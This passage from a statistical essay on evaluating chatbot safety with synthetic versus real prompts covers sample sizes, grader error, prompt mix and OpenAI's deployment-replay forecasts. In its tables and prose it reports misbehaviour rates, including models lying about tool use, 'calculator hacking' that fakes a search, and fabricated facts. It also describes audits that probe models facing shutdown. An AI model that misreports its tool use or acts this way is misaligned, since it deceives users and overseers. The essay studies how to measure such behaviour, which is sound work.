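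Equivalence tests need large samples when the margin is small, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. This is the last common objection to them, but a significance test on a small sample can't show equivalence. A small sample can also pass an equivalence test for the wrong reason. *The Deterministic Horizon* based its equivalence test on the averages of three runs, which shows how much results vary between runs but not how much they depend on the choice of problems. The paper says that comparing results problem by problem would have been stronger and needed no further calls to the model.

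## How many pairs a claim of equivalence needs

The number of pairs a study needs depends mainly on the margin and on how often the real and synthetic versions of an item get different outcomes. Pairs with different outcomes are called discordant, and ψ (psi) is their share of all n pairs. In the invented study, 37 of the 184 pairs were discordant, so ψ is about 0.2.

### The smallest difference a study can detect

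The standard error used so far is √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n, where b and c count the discordant pairs in each direction. When the difference is small, (b − c)² / n is negligible. In the invented study it is 0.05, next to 37 discordant pairs. Since b + c = ψn, this leaves

SE ≈ √(ψ/n)

For ψ = 0.2 and n = 184, this is still 3.3 points.

An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For a study to have an 80% chance of observing a difference that large, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. With 184 pairs, that is about 9 percentage points. If real prompts drew harmful responses 28% of the time and synthetic ones 20%, the study would miss the difference about one time in three.

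Solving for n shows that detecting a true difference δ takes 2.80² × ψ/δ² pairs. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) checked a slightly more exact version of this formula on three comparisons between real models. Samples of the recommended size detected the difference 80% to 83% of the time. The exact McNemar test needs somewhat more pairs. In simulations with sample sizes chosen for 80% power, its median power was 76%, compared with 79% for the mid-p test.

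Kotawala also warns that calculators designed for unpaired data can mislead. For rates of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 within pairs, the correct sample size is 1,028 pairs. Three of the five tools and formulas tested give a number that comes to 515 after the usual adjustment for pairing.

### The sample size for an equivalence test

For an equivalence test, power is the probability of concluding that the difference is inside the margin when it is, as Minitab's *Power for equivalence tests* defines it. The team has to pass both one-sided tests. If the true difference is zero, both are equally hard to pass, so 80% power allows a 10% chance of failure on each side. The margin m must then be at least 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors wide, where 1.645 is the cut-off for each test and 1.282 provides the 90% chance of passing it. This gives

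n ≈ ψ(1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

| Share of discordant pairs (ψ) | Difference that 184 pairs can detect | Pairs for a 10-point margin | Pairs for a 5-point margin | Pairs for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5 points | 86 | 343 | 2,140 |
| 0.2 | 9.2 points | 171 | 685 | 4,280 |
| 0.4 | 13.1 points | 343 | 1,370 | 8,560 |

At ψ = 0.2, 184 pairs are just enough for a margin of 10 points but too few for a margin of 5. The 90% interval extends 1.645 × 3.3 = 5.4 points either side of the observed difference, so it would not fit inside the 5-point margin even if the observed difference were zero. A sample with only 30 discordant pairs, split 15 to 15, would just pass, but only about one study in a hundred would pass by chance in this way.

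Halving ψ helps as much as doubling the number of pairs, so close matching is useful. But a team could also lower ψ by having the generator copy the real posts almost word for word, and the result would then apply only to near-copies.

The formula assumes that the true difference is zero, so it gives too few pairs if there is a real difference. With 685 pairs, ψ = 0.2 and a margin of 5 points, power falls from 80% to 73% if the true difference is 1 point, to 54% if it is 2 and to 32% if it is 3. At 2 points, the team would need about 1,370 pairs for 80% power. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives a similar example for two separate groups, where allowing for a true difference of a fifth of the margin raises the sample from 88 to 109 people per group. Synthetic prompts are unlikely to match real ones exactly, so a study planned for a difference of zero will often be inconclusive.

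### Why more tasks, models or runs do not replace items

Chu and colleagues tested each of their 184 posts and its rewrite in nine tasks, which gives 1,656 pairs of responses per model. These pairs are not independent. If a rewrite removes the slang that hid a post's meaning from the model, it may change the outcome in several tasks at once.

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect,

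1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of results per item and ρ is the correlation between results from the same item. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth. With nine tasks and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.4, so the 1,656 pairs of responses are worth about 490.

This is still better than 184, because the extra tasks provide some new information. But the equivalent number of independent pairs cannot exceed n/ρ, which here is about 610, however many tasks the team adds. If all nine models' results had the same correlation of 0.3, combining them would give 14,904 pairs of responses, which would be about as informative as 600 independent pairs. The gain applies only to the average over tasks and models, so for translation on one model the team still has 184 pairs.

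Chu and colleagues don't report ρ, so 0.3 is an assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives some idea of realistic values. One of its examples is MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for this repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled.

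Those figures describe a single model's scores, but a paired comparison depends on how strongly the differences between two models' scores are correlated within each group. Kotawala measured this for nine pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 14 subjects, treating each subject's questions as a group. The median design effect was 1.9, with a range of 1.0 to 31.5. In the most extreme case, the gap between the two models came mostly from particular subjects, which raised the number of questions needed to detect it from 432 to 13,621. The correlation in that case was only 0.036, but it had a large effect because the groups averaged 859 questions.

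Forum posts can form groups in the same way. If two hundred posts come from ten long threads, posts within a thread might share slang, writers and an argument, and the generator might handle one thread badly and the others well. Taking one post per thread avoids this. If that leaves too few posts, the team can take several per thread and multiply the required number of pairs by the design effect. With three posts per thread and a correlation of 0.2 between the differences within a thread, it would need 1.4 times as many pairs.

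Running each prompt several times reduces only the randomness in the model's answers. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, two models answer 198 questions, and increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions.

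How much repeated runs help therefore depends on how much their results vary. Chu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01, and when they ran 50 texts three times on each model, the results hardly changed, so more runs would have added almost no information. Lowering the temperature is no substitute for more items either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions. A model that answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at normal temperature may, at zero, always get the first right and the second wrong.

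*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit code, reports design effects of 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes for 13 repeats of each task. With a design effect of 12.4, 13 repeats of each of 36 tasks would give about as much information as 38 independent results, hardly more than running each task once. The paper acknowledges that its statistical power depends on the 36 tasks. For one model, the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points, so the paper treats an observed effect of 27.6 points as neither shown nor ruled out.

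### Rare behaviours

If none of 184 prompts draws a harmful response, the true rate could still be well above zero. When the rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/n for large n (the rule of three).

If none of 184 prompts produces a harmful response, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is 1.6%. That result is consistent with up to 16,000 harmful responses per million similar messages. With no harmful responses in 100,000 prompts, the limit falls to 0.003%, or 30 per million. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 prompts without a single harmful response.

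These limits apply to each kind of prompt separately. If neither the real nor the synthetic versions draw a harmful response in 184 pairs, the real rate could still be 1% and the synthetic rate 0.1%, a tenfold difference. To compare rare rates by their ratio, a study needs a minimum number of harmful responses, which determines how many pairs it needs. If the harmful responses all fall in different pairs, the study needs about 36 from each kind of prompt to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within a factor of two. At a rate of 0.1%, that means about 36,000 pairs. With stricter limits of 0.80 and 1.25 on the ratio, it needs about 340 harmful responses from each kind, or 340,000 pairs.

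Few teams have that many real prompts, so for rare behaviours a paired comparison will usually be too small to support the rate claim, even if no harmful responses appear.

### Subgroups and interactions

To claim equivalence in each of ten harm categories, the team needs enough pairs in every category. If 184 pairs are spread evenly, each category has about 18, and the difference within a category has a standard error of about 10 points. For a 5-point margin at ψ = 0.2, the team would need 685 pairs per category, or 6,850 in total.

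Even that may not be enough to show equivalence in all ten categories. If each category has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,240 pairs per category. As with the two one-sided tests, claiming equivalence in all ten needs no stricter significance level, because every test must pass. The team does need a stricter level if it plans to claim equivalence for whichever categories happen to pass, because ten attempts give more chances of a false success.

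Correcting for multiple comparisons can greatly increase the number of pairs needed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, calculates that 100 pairs can detect a difference as small as 0.28 standard deviations in a single comparison. Correcting for all the comparisons among 37 models raises the smallest detectable difference to 0.48, and detecting a difference of 0.28 would then take almost three times as many pairs.

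Interactions take more pairs to measure than overall differences. Suppose a team wants to know whether the gap between real and synthetic prompts is the same for self-harm as for hate speech. If each category contains half the pairs, the standard error of each category's gap is about 1.4 times the overall one. Subtracting one gap from the other multiplies the standard error by about 1.4 again, to twice the overall one. For the same precision, the team needs four times as many pairs, or about 2,740 for a 5-point margin.

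The effect claim is easier to test because the team can run every pair under both system prompts. In the earlier example, the interaction had a standard deviation of 60 points per pair, so its variance, 0.6² = 0.36, replaces ψ in the formula. A 5-point margin then requires about 1,230 pairs, each with four responses. If the warm system prompt adds only 4 points on synthetic prompts, a margin of half that effect, or 2 points, requires about 7,700 pairs.

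### Grader error

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses it leaves unflagged. If both are the same for real and synthetic prompts, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 shrink every difference to 85% of its true size.

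Grader errors also create discordant pairs where none exist. Suppose, as before, that the grader is 80% accurate on both harmful and harmless responses, which shrinks differences to 60% of their size, and that it makes its errors independently within each pair. A true ψ of 0.2 then appears as about 0.39. Together, the two effects raise the smallest true difference that 184 pairs can detect from 9 points to about 22. (If the grader tends to make the same mistake on both halves of a pair, the loss is smaller.)

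Shrinkage makes it easier to claim equivalence wrongly. With this grader, a team that applies its 5-point margin to the measured rates is allowing a true difference of up to 8.3 points. To show that the true rates are within 5 points of each other, it must show that the measured rates are within 3, which takes about 3,730 pairs instead of 685.

Unequal errors are worse, because a larger sample does not reduce them. Suppose the true harmful-response rate is 24% on real prompts and 20% on synthetic ones. The grader flags 95% of harmful responses to synthetic prompts but only 80% of those to real prompts, perhaps because they repeat slang it doesn't know. It also wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses of both kinds. The measured rates are then

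- real: 0.80 × 24% + 0.05 × 76% = 23%
- synthetic: 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%

The four-point difference has disappeared, and collecting more pairs would only make the team more confident that it was zero.

The team therefore has to check the grader on both synthetic and real prompts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a judge's error rates may not carry over from one AI agent to another.

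If the team knows the sensitivity and specificity for each kind of prompt, it can correct the bias by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured rate and dividing the result by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This gives (23% − 5%)/0.75 = 24% for real prompts and (23% − 5%)/0.90 = 20% for synthetic ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a corrected estimate of this kind with a confidence interval.

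In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends prediction-powered inference. The LLM judge scores every response, people score a small sample, and the judge's average error in that sample is used to correct the full result. Arawjo warns that the correction is still needed when the judge and humans agree closely. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

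Correcting for the grader's errors also adds noise. If the grader is wrong about 6% of responses, a correction based on 300 human labels for each kind of prompt has a standard error of about 2 points. The standard error from 685 pairs is only 1.7 points, so the number of human labels could limit the study's precision more than the number of pairs does.

### A worked plan

Suppose a team wants to show that a chatbot's harmful-response rate on rewritten posts about drinking is within 5 percentage points of its rate on the real posts. It starts with a pilot of 60 pairs, with no more than one post from any writer or thread, and has people grade the responses. Twelve pairs are discordant, so the estimate of ψ is 0.2.

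Sixty pairs give only a rough estimate of ψ. The 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.32, so the main study could need anywhere from 400 to 1,090 pairs. The team plans for 0.25. Without a pilot, it could have used the upper limit given in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which is the sum of the two rates minus twice their product, or 0.32 if both rates are about 20%.

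The pilot should not determine the margin or the expected difference, because it is too small to measure either. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a medical comparison of AI models, shows the risk. The researchers planned for a difference of 18 points, based on accuracies of 72% and 54%. Detecting that difference required 156 cases after correcting for six comparisons. But the discordant cases in their 30-case pilot split 7 to 4, which implies a difference of only 10 points if they come from the same two models. Detecting 10 points would take about 430 cases.

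The drinking study's team bases its margin on the decision it has to make, and assumes a true difference of 1 point to be cautious. It also expects to lose 8% of pairs when it checks the rewrites, the same share Chu and colleagues lost.

| Assumption added | Number needed |
|---|---|
| ψ = 0.20, no true difference | 685 pairs |
| ψ = 0.25 | 856 pairs |
| True difference of 1 point | 1,012 pairs |
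| 8% of pairs lost in checking | 1,100 posts |

Halfway through, the team can count the discordant pairs without looking at which version got the harmful response. If ψ is higher than expected, the team can collect more posts. Nobody has seen the difference between the versions, so the team can't choose to stop when the result looks favourable.

An automatic grader scores the 2,024 responses. People who don't know which responses came from real posts then regrade every discordant pair and a random 300 of the pairs the grader scored as concordant, and the team weights those 300 to represent all such pairs. This uses the graders' time better than labelling responses at random, because most of the information about the difference is in the discordant pairs. The procedure still adds some uncertainty. If the automatic grader misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones,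 power falls from 80% to about 72%, so the team may want to regrade more pairs or collect more posts.

If the forum has only 400 usable posts, the smallest equivalence margin the team can test with 80% power is about 7 points, even with perfect grading and no true difference. The team should decide before running the study whether an error of that size is acceptable.

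## The mix of prompts that matched pairs leave out

Suppose the drinking study finds that the chatbot's harmful-response rate on rewritten posts is within 5 points of its rate on real ones. The team then has the generator write 2,000 new messages about drinking, sleep, work stress and other topics users might raise, and reports how many draw a harmful response. That figure could be badly wrong even if the generator imitates every kind of message perfectly, because the 2,000 messages may contain those kinds in different proportions than real users' messages do.

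The prompt mix is the proportion of each kind of prompt in a dataset or in actual use. Both prompts in a matched pair are of the same kind, so the two sides of a paired comparison always have the same mix. The synthetic dataset that the team later uses may have a very different mix.

### Splitting the gap between two overall rates

To see how much the mix matters, the team sorts all the prompts into types, such as topics. For each type, let

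- w be its share of the real prompts
- v be its share of the synthetic prompts
- r be the harmful-response rate on real prompts of that type
- s be the harmful-response rate on synthetic prompts of that type

Adding up over the types, the overall real rate is Σwr and the overall synthetic rate is Σvs. The gap between them is

Σwr − Σvs = Σw(r − s) + Σ(w − v)s

The within-type part, Σw(r − s), comes from the model treating real and synthetic prompts of the same type differently. The mix part, Σ(w − v)s, comes from differences in how common each type is in the two sets. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of decomposition in 1955, and economists use it to study wage gaps between men and women.

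Matched pairs drawn at random from real prompts estimate the within-type part but not the mix part, because they contain no information about v.

Suppose a chatbot responds harmfully to 1% of ordinary messages and 21% of messages that express distress, whether a person or a machine wrote them. If 90% of real messages are ordinary and 10% express distress, the harmful response rate on real messages is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%. If the generator wrote equal numbers of each type, the rate on synthetic messages is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% = 11%. Matched pairs would show no difference, because the within-type part is zero. The mix part is (0.9 − 0.5) × 1 + (0.1 − 0.5) × 21 = −8 points, which is the whole gap between the real and synthetic rates.

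The two parts can also cancel. Suppose the synthetic messages from people in distress are so explicit that the chatbot responds harmfully to only 5% of them. The synthetic rate is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%, the same as the real rate, even though the synthetic messages understate the risk to distressed users by a factor of four. This error would show up in matched pairs but not in a comparison of overall rates.

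The size of each part depends partly on which weights the formula uses. If it instead weighted the within-type differences by v and the differences in mix by r, the two parts in the cancelling example would change from +1.6 and −1.6 points to +8 and −8. Weighting by w makes more sense for predicting real use, because it counts each type of prompt as often as users send it.

A wrong mix can also undermine the ranking claim and the effect claim. Suppose model A has the rates above, and model B responds harmfully to 2% of ordinary messages and 15% of distressed ones. A is slightly safer on the real mix, at 3.0% against B's 3.3%, but B is clearly safer on the equal mix, at 8.5% against A's 11%. Now suppose a warm system prompt raises A's rate on distressed messages from 21% to 31% and doesn't change its rate on ordinary ones. A's overall rate rises by 1 percentage point on the real mix and 5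 on the equal one.

Changing the mix of prompt types doesn't affect the ranking if one model is safer on every type, or the estimated effect if that effect is the same on every type. The overall rate is more sensitive to the mix, because it stays the same under every mix only if all types have the same rate.

### Mixes that nobody sampled

Designers of safety datasets often choose the mix of prompts themselves. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) drew harmful queries from several benchmarks, including SORRY-Bench, which it describes as 440 unsafe instructions balanced across categories. *The Safety Operator* (2026), a paper on controlling how models express safety instructions, added 200 synthetic pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to an existing benchmark. It set quotas of 23% of the pairs for fraud and deception and 3% for self-harm, and required every prompt to be a direct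 command of 12 to 14 words.

Quotas are useful for comparing categories because they guarantee enough prompts in each. But they also determine how much each category counts in an average over all the prompts, and nobody has shown that real users send requests in those proportions.

When researchers don't set quotas, the generator's habits determine the mix. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared the two kinds of question for a university chatbot in Warsaw that finds the right web page before it answers. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's pages. The real side was 322 questions from 89 students, whom the researchers had asked in a survey what they had recently needed to know. (Survey answers are not quite real prompts, and Kucia and Gawlik suspect that tired respondents wrote less than they would to a chatbot.)

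| | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About the academic calendar | none | 7.5% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| About thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Share answered by the three most common pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |

The last row covers only the 165 student questions that a fixed page could answer. The other 49% of student questions needed live or personal information, or were too vague. Every synthetic question had an answer, because the generator wrote each question from a page that contained its answer.

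Kucia and Gawlik scored search systems by how often the right page appeared in the top five results. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the students' questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones, entirely because the students' questions were more concentrated on a few pages. The three real systems they tested scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on the synthetic questions, but the best of them scored 0.545 on the students' questions, the same as the fixed list.

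The difference in size between the two sets does not explain the difference in their mix of topics. On Kucia and Gawlik's scale of topic difference, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the synthetic and student sets were 0.203 apart, while random samples of 165 synthetic questions were on average 0.016 from the full synthetic set. Generating more questions covered more pages but hardly any new topics.

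The mix of topics only partly explains why the search systems did worse on the students' questions. The drop remained significant after the researchers controlled for topic, and it appeared in six of the seven largest shared topics, so the students' short wording probably made their questions harder too.

Kucia and Gawlik also say that the ranking of systems reverses between synthetic questions and students' real ones. The best system on synthetic questions combines keyword matching with a search by meaning. It scored 0.896 on those questions, against 0.849 for the same software without keyword matching. On the students' questions it scored 0.527 against 0.545, which is 87 correct results against 90. A difference of three questions is too small to show that the order reverses, but the results suggest that keyword matching helps less on real questions, or not at all. It also makes each search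 on those questions take 1.7 times as long.

Real chats about security and privacy contain requests that an expert writing test questions might not think of. Earlier evaluations used common misconceptions and frequently asked questions that experts had compiled. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* sorted 450 of its WildChat prompts into themes. A third were requests for general knowledge, which expert-written questions cover well. But people also wanted help appealing against a ban from a social network, or a reply that would waste a scammer's time. Some asked the chatbot for its own API key, and others wanted to get round restrictions on a school laptop. In about 7% of the prompts, people asked for help with an attack or exploit, sometimes presenting it as professional or educational work.

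The study has no synthetic prompts to compare these with, so it can't show that a generator would miss them. Its percentages also don't describe real traffic, because the researchers took 50 prompts from each of nine categories regardless of how common the category was. They had also removed conversations flagged as toxic, very long prompts, and prompts with known jailbreak openings.

Its scores show how a ranking can depend on the mix. On 270 requests for advice, 30 per category, GPT 5.5 averaged 8.67 out of 10, Gemini 3.1 averaged 8.52 and Claude 4.7 averaged 8.47. But GPT 5.5 came first in only five of the nine categories. Gemini led in three, including social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), and Claude led in one. A test set with a large enough share of social engineering prompts would therefore put Gemini first, even if the prompts themselves stayed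 the same.

### Real conversations replayed with a new model

OpenAI avoids an artificial mix of prompts when it forecasts how new models will misbehave. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next response. These conversation openings keep the topics, lengths and odd wording of actual use in roughly their natural proportions. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking checked the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged served as a forecast. After the release, the team ran the same grader on the new model's actual conversations.

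The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so even this mix covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

In the main test, the team forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from the openings of GPT-5.2 conversations and compared the forecasts with about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from March 2026. The table gives cases per 100,000 responses for selected categories. The error is the ratio between the forecast and observed rates, with the larger divided by the smaller.

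| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
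| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of 1.5× over all the forecasts, including retrospective ones for earlier models. The team had predicted that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than the simplest alternative, which was to assume that the model would behave like GPT-5.2. The forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). They did better where behaviour had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which is where a company most needs a forecast, and were closer in 8 of those 11 categories.

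The timing was slightly less strict than the word "pre-registered" in OpenAI's summary suggests. The team registered its forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March, then improved the method and replaced them in April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results.

### Real text with the wrong mix

Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, a set of evaluations that OpenAI uses to decide whether to release a model. The set consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are useful here because only their selection is artificial.

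GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence, but the rate of violent content observed in real use was more than a thousand times lower, at 13.7 per 100,000. For non-violent wrongdoing, the rate was higher in real use, at 11.4 cases per 100,000 compared with 0.0% on the challenging prompts. Differences in grading may explain some of this, but they could not plausibly account for a factor of a thousand.

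OpenAI used earlier models to estimate how scores on the challenging prompts translate into observed rates, and applied the result to GPT-5.4, rather than treating the 16.9% as a forecast of real use. Forecasts from the replayed conversations were still more accurate in six of nine categories. The p-value for this comparison was 0.047, but the team corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the results and says the test should not count as confirmation.

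The challenging prompts also poorly predicted whether a new model would be better or worse than the last. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and the challenging prompts predicted 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six failures were on extremism, where they scored 0.0% for every model and so could not show a change.

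Hard prompts are also meant to find failures too rare to turn up in ordinary traffic. OpenAI says its replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A deliberately unrepresentative set of prompts, real or synthetic, is better for finding such behaviour, as long as nobody treats its failure rate as the rate in actual use.

### Openings and environment

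Williams and colleagues separated the errors caused by older openings from those caused by the test environment by also running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations:

- Comparing those results with GPT-5.4's observed rates shows the error from the environment, because the model and the openings are the same.
- Comparing them with GPT-5.4's results on GPT-5.2 openings shows the error from the openings, because the model and the environment are the same.

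The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The team suspects it generated the responses with different software from the live service, and has since fixed the mismatch. Tools are a harder problem, since a replayed web search or file edit may not return what it would have in the original conversation.

The error from the openings approximates the mix part of the decomposition, since real users wrote the messages on both sides. The two differ because the openings also contain earlier responses, which GPT-5.2 wrote in one set and GPT-5.4 in the other. The comparison also covers two releases only a couple of months apart. Among earlier models, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although changes to system prompts may explain some of that.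 *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) similarly finds that models do worse after deployment when users' prompts move away from the data used to tune them.

A team that compares its synthetic results with rates from a live service faces the same two sources of error, and the synthetic text adds a third. Unless the team also runs some real prompts in its own test environment, it may blame the synthetic prompts for a fault in the software.

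### WildChat instead of private data

Williams and colleagues based their WildChat forecasts on 100,000 random conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the mean error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a blog post by two members of the same team, extended this to five models by adding o3 and GPT-5, so its figures differ from the paper's. On the misalignment categories, such as lying about tools, the mean error was 3.6× when the grader could see the model's reasoning and 4.0× when it could not, compared with 2.5× and 3.1× in the paper. Across all 19 categories in the post, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of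 the observed rate. The rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the predictions are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

WildChat did worst on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic use, in which a model uses tools to work through a task. These categories include lying about tools, claiming to be working in the background and calculator hacking. WildChat contains mostly short chats without tools. In the subset used for the post, about 67% of conversations had one or two user turns, and 3% were a single greeting.

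The post reports that errors were about 37 times larger in the six agentic categories than in the others. This is hard to reconcile with its mean error of 3.6× for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six. The 37 refers to "raw" errors, so the two figures probably come from different calculations, perhaps with and without an adjustment for very rare events. The post also reports that a likelihood-based measure of error was significantly higher for the agentic categories, which is better evidence that WildChat lacks the situations in which these failures occur.

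### A yardstick for synthetic prompts

None of these forecasts used synthetic user messages. WildChat and ChatGPT traffic are both real data, so comparing them can't show whether synthetic prompts would do better or worse, but it does provide a benchmark. A synthetic set that predicted the same rates with a mean error of 2.4× would be about as accurate as the public conversations that outside researchers already have, and one with a mean error of 1.75× would be as accurate as OpenAI's own recent logs.

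The same figures help in choosing an equivalence margin. Drug regulators' limits of 0.80 to 1.25 on a ratio would be unreasonably strict for forecasts of real use, because even forecasts based on real conversations from the previous release usually miss by more than that. A factor of two would be demanding but achievable for many behaviours. A team can still justify stricter limits for a paired comparison in a single test environment, because both sides share the same environment and mix of prompts.

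Nobody appears to have run this test on a synthetic prompt set. OpenAI could run synthetic sets on its models and publish only the errors, without releasing private conversations.

### Ranking models on WildChat and with synthetic audits

Sheahan and Carroll provide some more direct evidence for the ranking claim. They took 10,000 WildChat prompts and collected responses from 15 models by four companies. They then had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each response contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories.

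They compared the resulting order with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations. The scores come from Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), which explains how such audits work. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and a separate judge model grades the conversation. Leike calls the method "very imperfect" but the best measure of alignment so far.

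Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. If there were no ties, one model's rank differed by two places and two others' ranks differed by one. The rankings were this similar even though WildChat has ordinary requests from several years ago and Petri's scenarios are synthetic, long and designed to provoke serious misbehaviour.

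Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the rankings agree and don't claim to know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as complying too readily, inventing facts or refusing the wrong things. In that case both rankings would reflect general quality, and WildChat results would be weaker evidence of how a model would behave when the stakes are high.

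Under either explanation, changing the mix of prompts would have little effect on the ranking, because a model that is better at nearly everything ranks higher whatever the proportions. A simpler possibility is that newer models do better on both tests. Leike describes large improvements during 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 much better aligned than Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.5 better still. If both rankings mostly followed release date, they would also agree closely.

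The comparison also has practical weaknesses. Some points in Leike's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented. They acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the WildChat ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order (0.971), but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

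Agreement was much weaker for models that resemble one another. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five OpenAI models within each category, first by WildChat rates and then by observed rates, the average correlation was 0.57. Researchers can probably use either kind of prompt to tell whether this year's models are safer than last year's, but if they compare two recent models from one company on self-harm advice, a different mix of prompts might change which one looks worse.

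### Reweighting and when it fails

If a team knows the real mix, it can correct its synthetic results by weighting each type's rate by that type's real share instead of its synthetic share, which gives a corrected rate of Σws. In the first example, this changes the synthetic 11% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%, which is correct. Statisticians call this post-stratification when the prompts are sorted into types after the data are collected.

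With reweighting, an unbalanced sample can give a more precise estimate than a random one. With 500 ordinary and 500 distressed messages, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.44 points. A random sample of 1,000 messages from the real mix would have a standard error of 0.54 points, because it would contain only about 100 distressed messages, which cause most of the harm. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it.

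*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) had a model rewrite benchmark prompts in the styles of different personas, but some rewrites didn't keep the original meaning. To prevent these failures from making the test easier or harder, it used post-stratification, sorting the original prompts into ten groups by how well models did on them and weighting each group by its share of the original set. Matched pairs have a similar problem when the generator refuses to rewrite a team's most explicit posts. The team could use the same method, provided that some successfully rewritten posts are similar in difficulty to the lost ones and resemble them.

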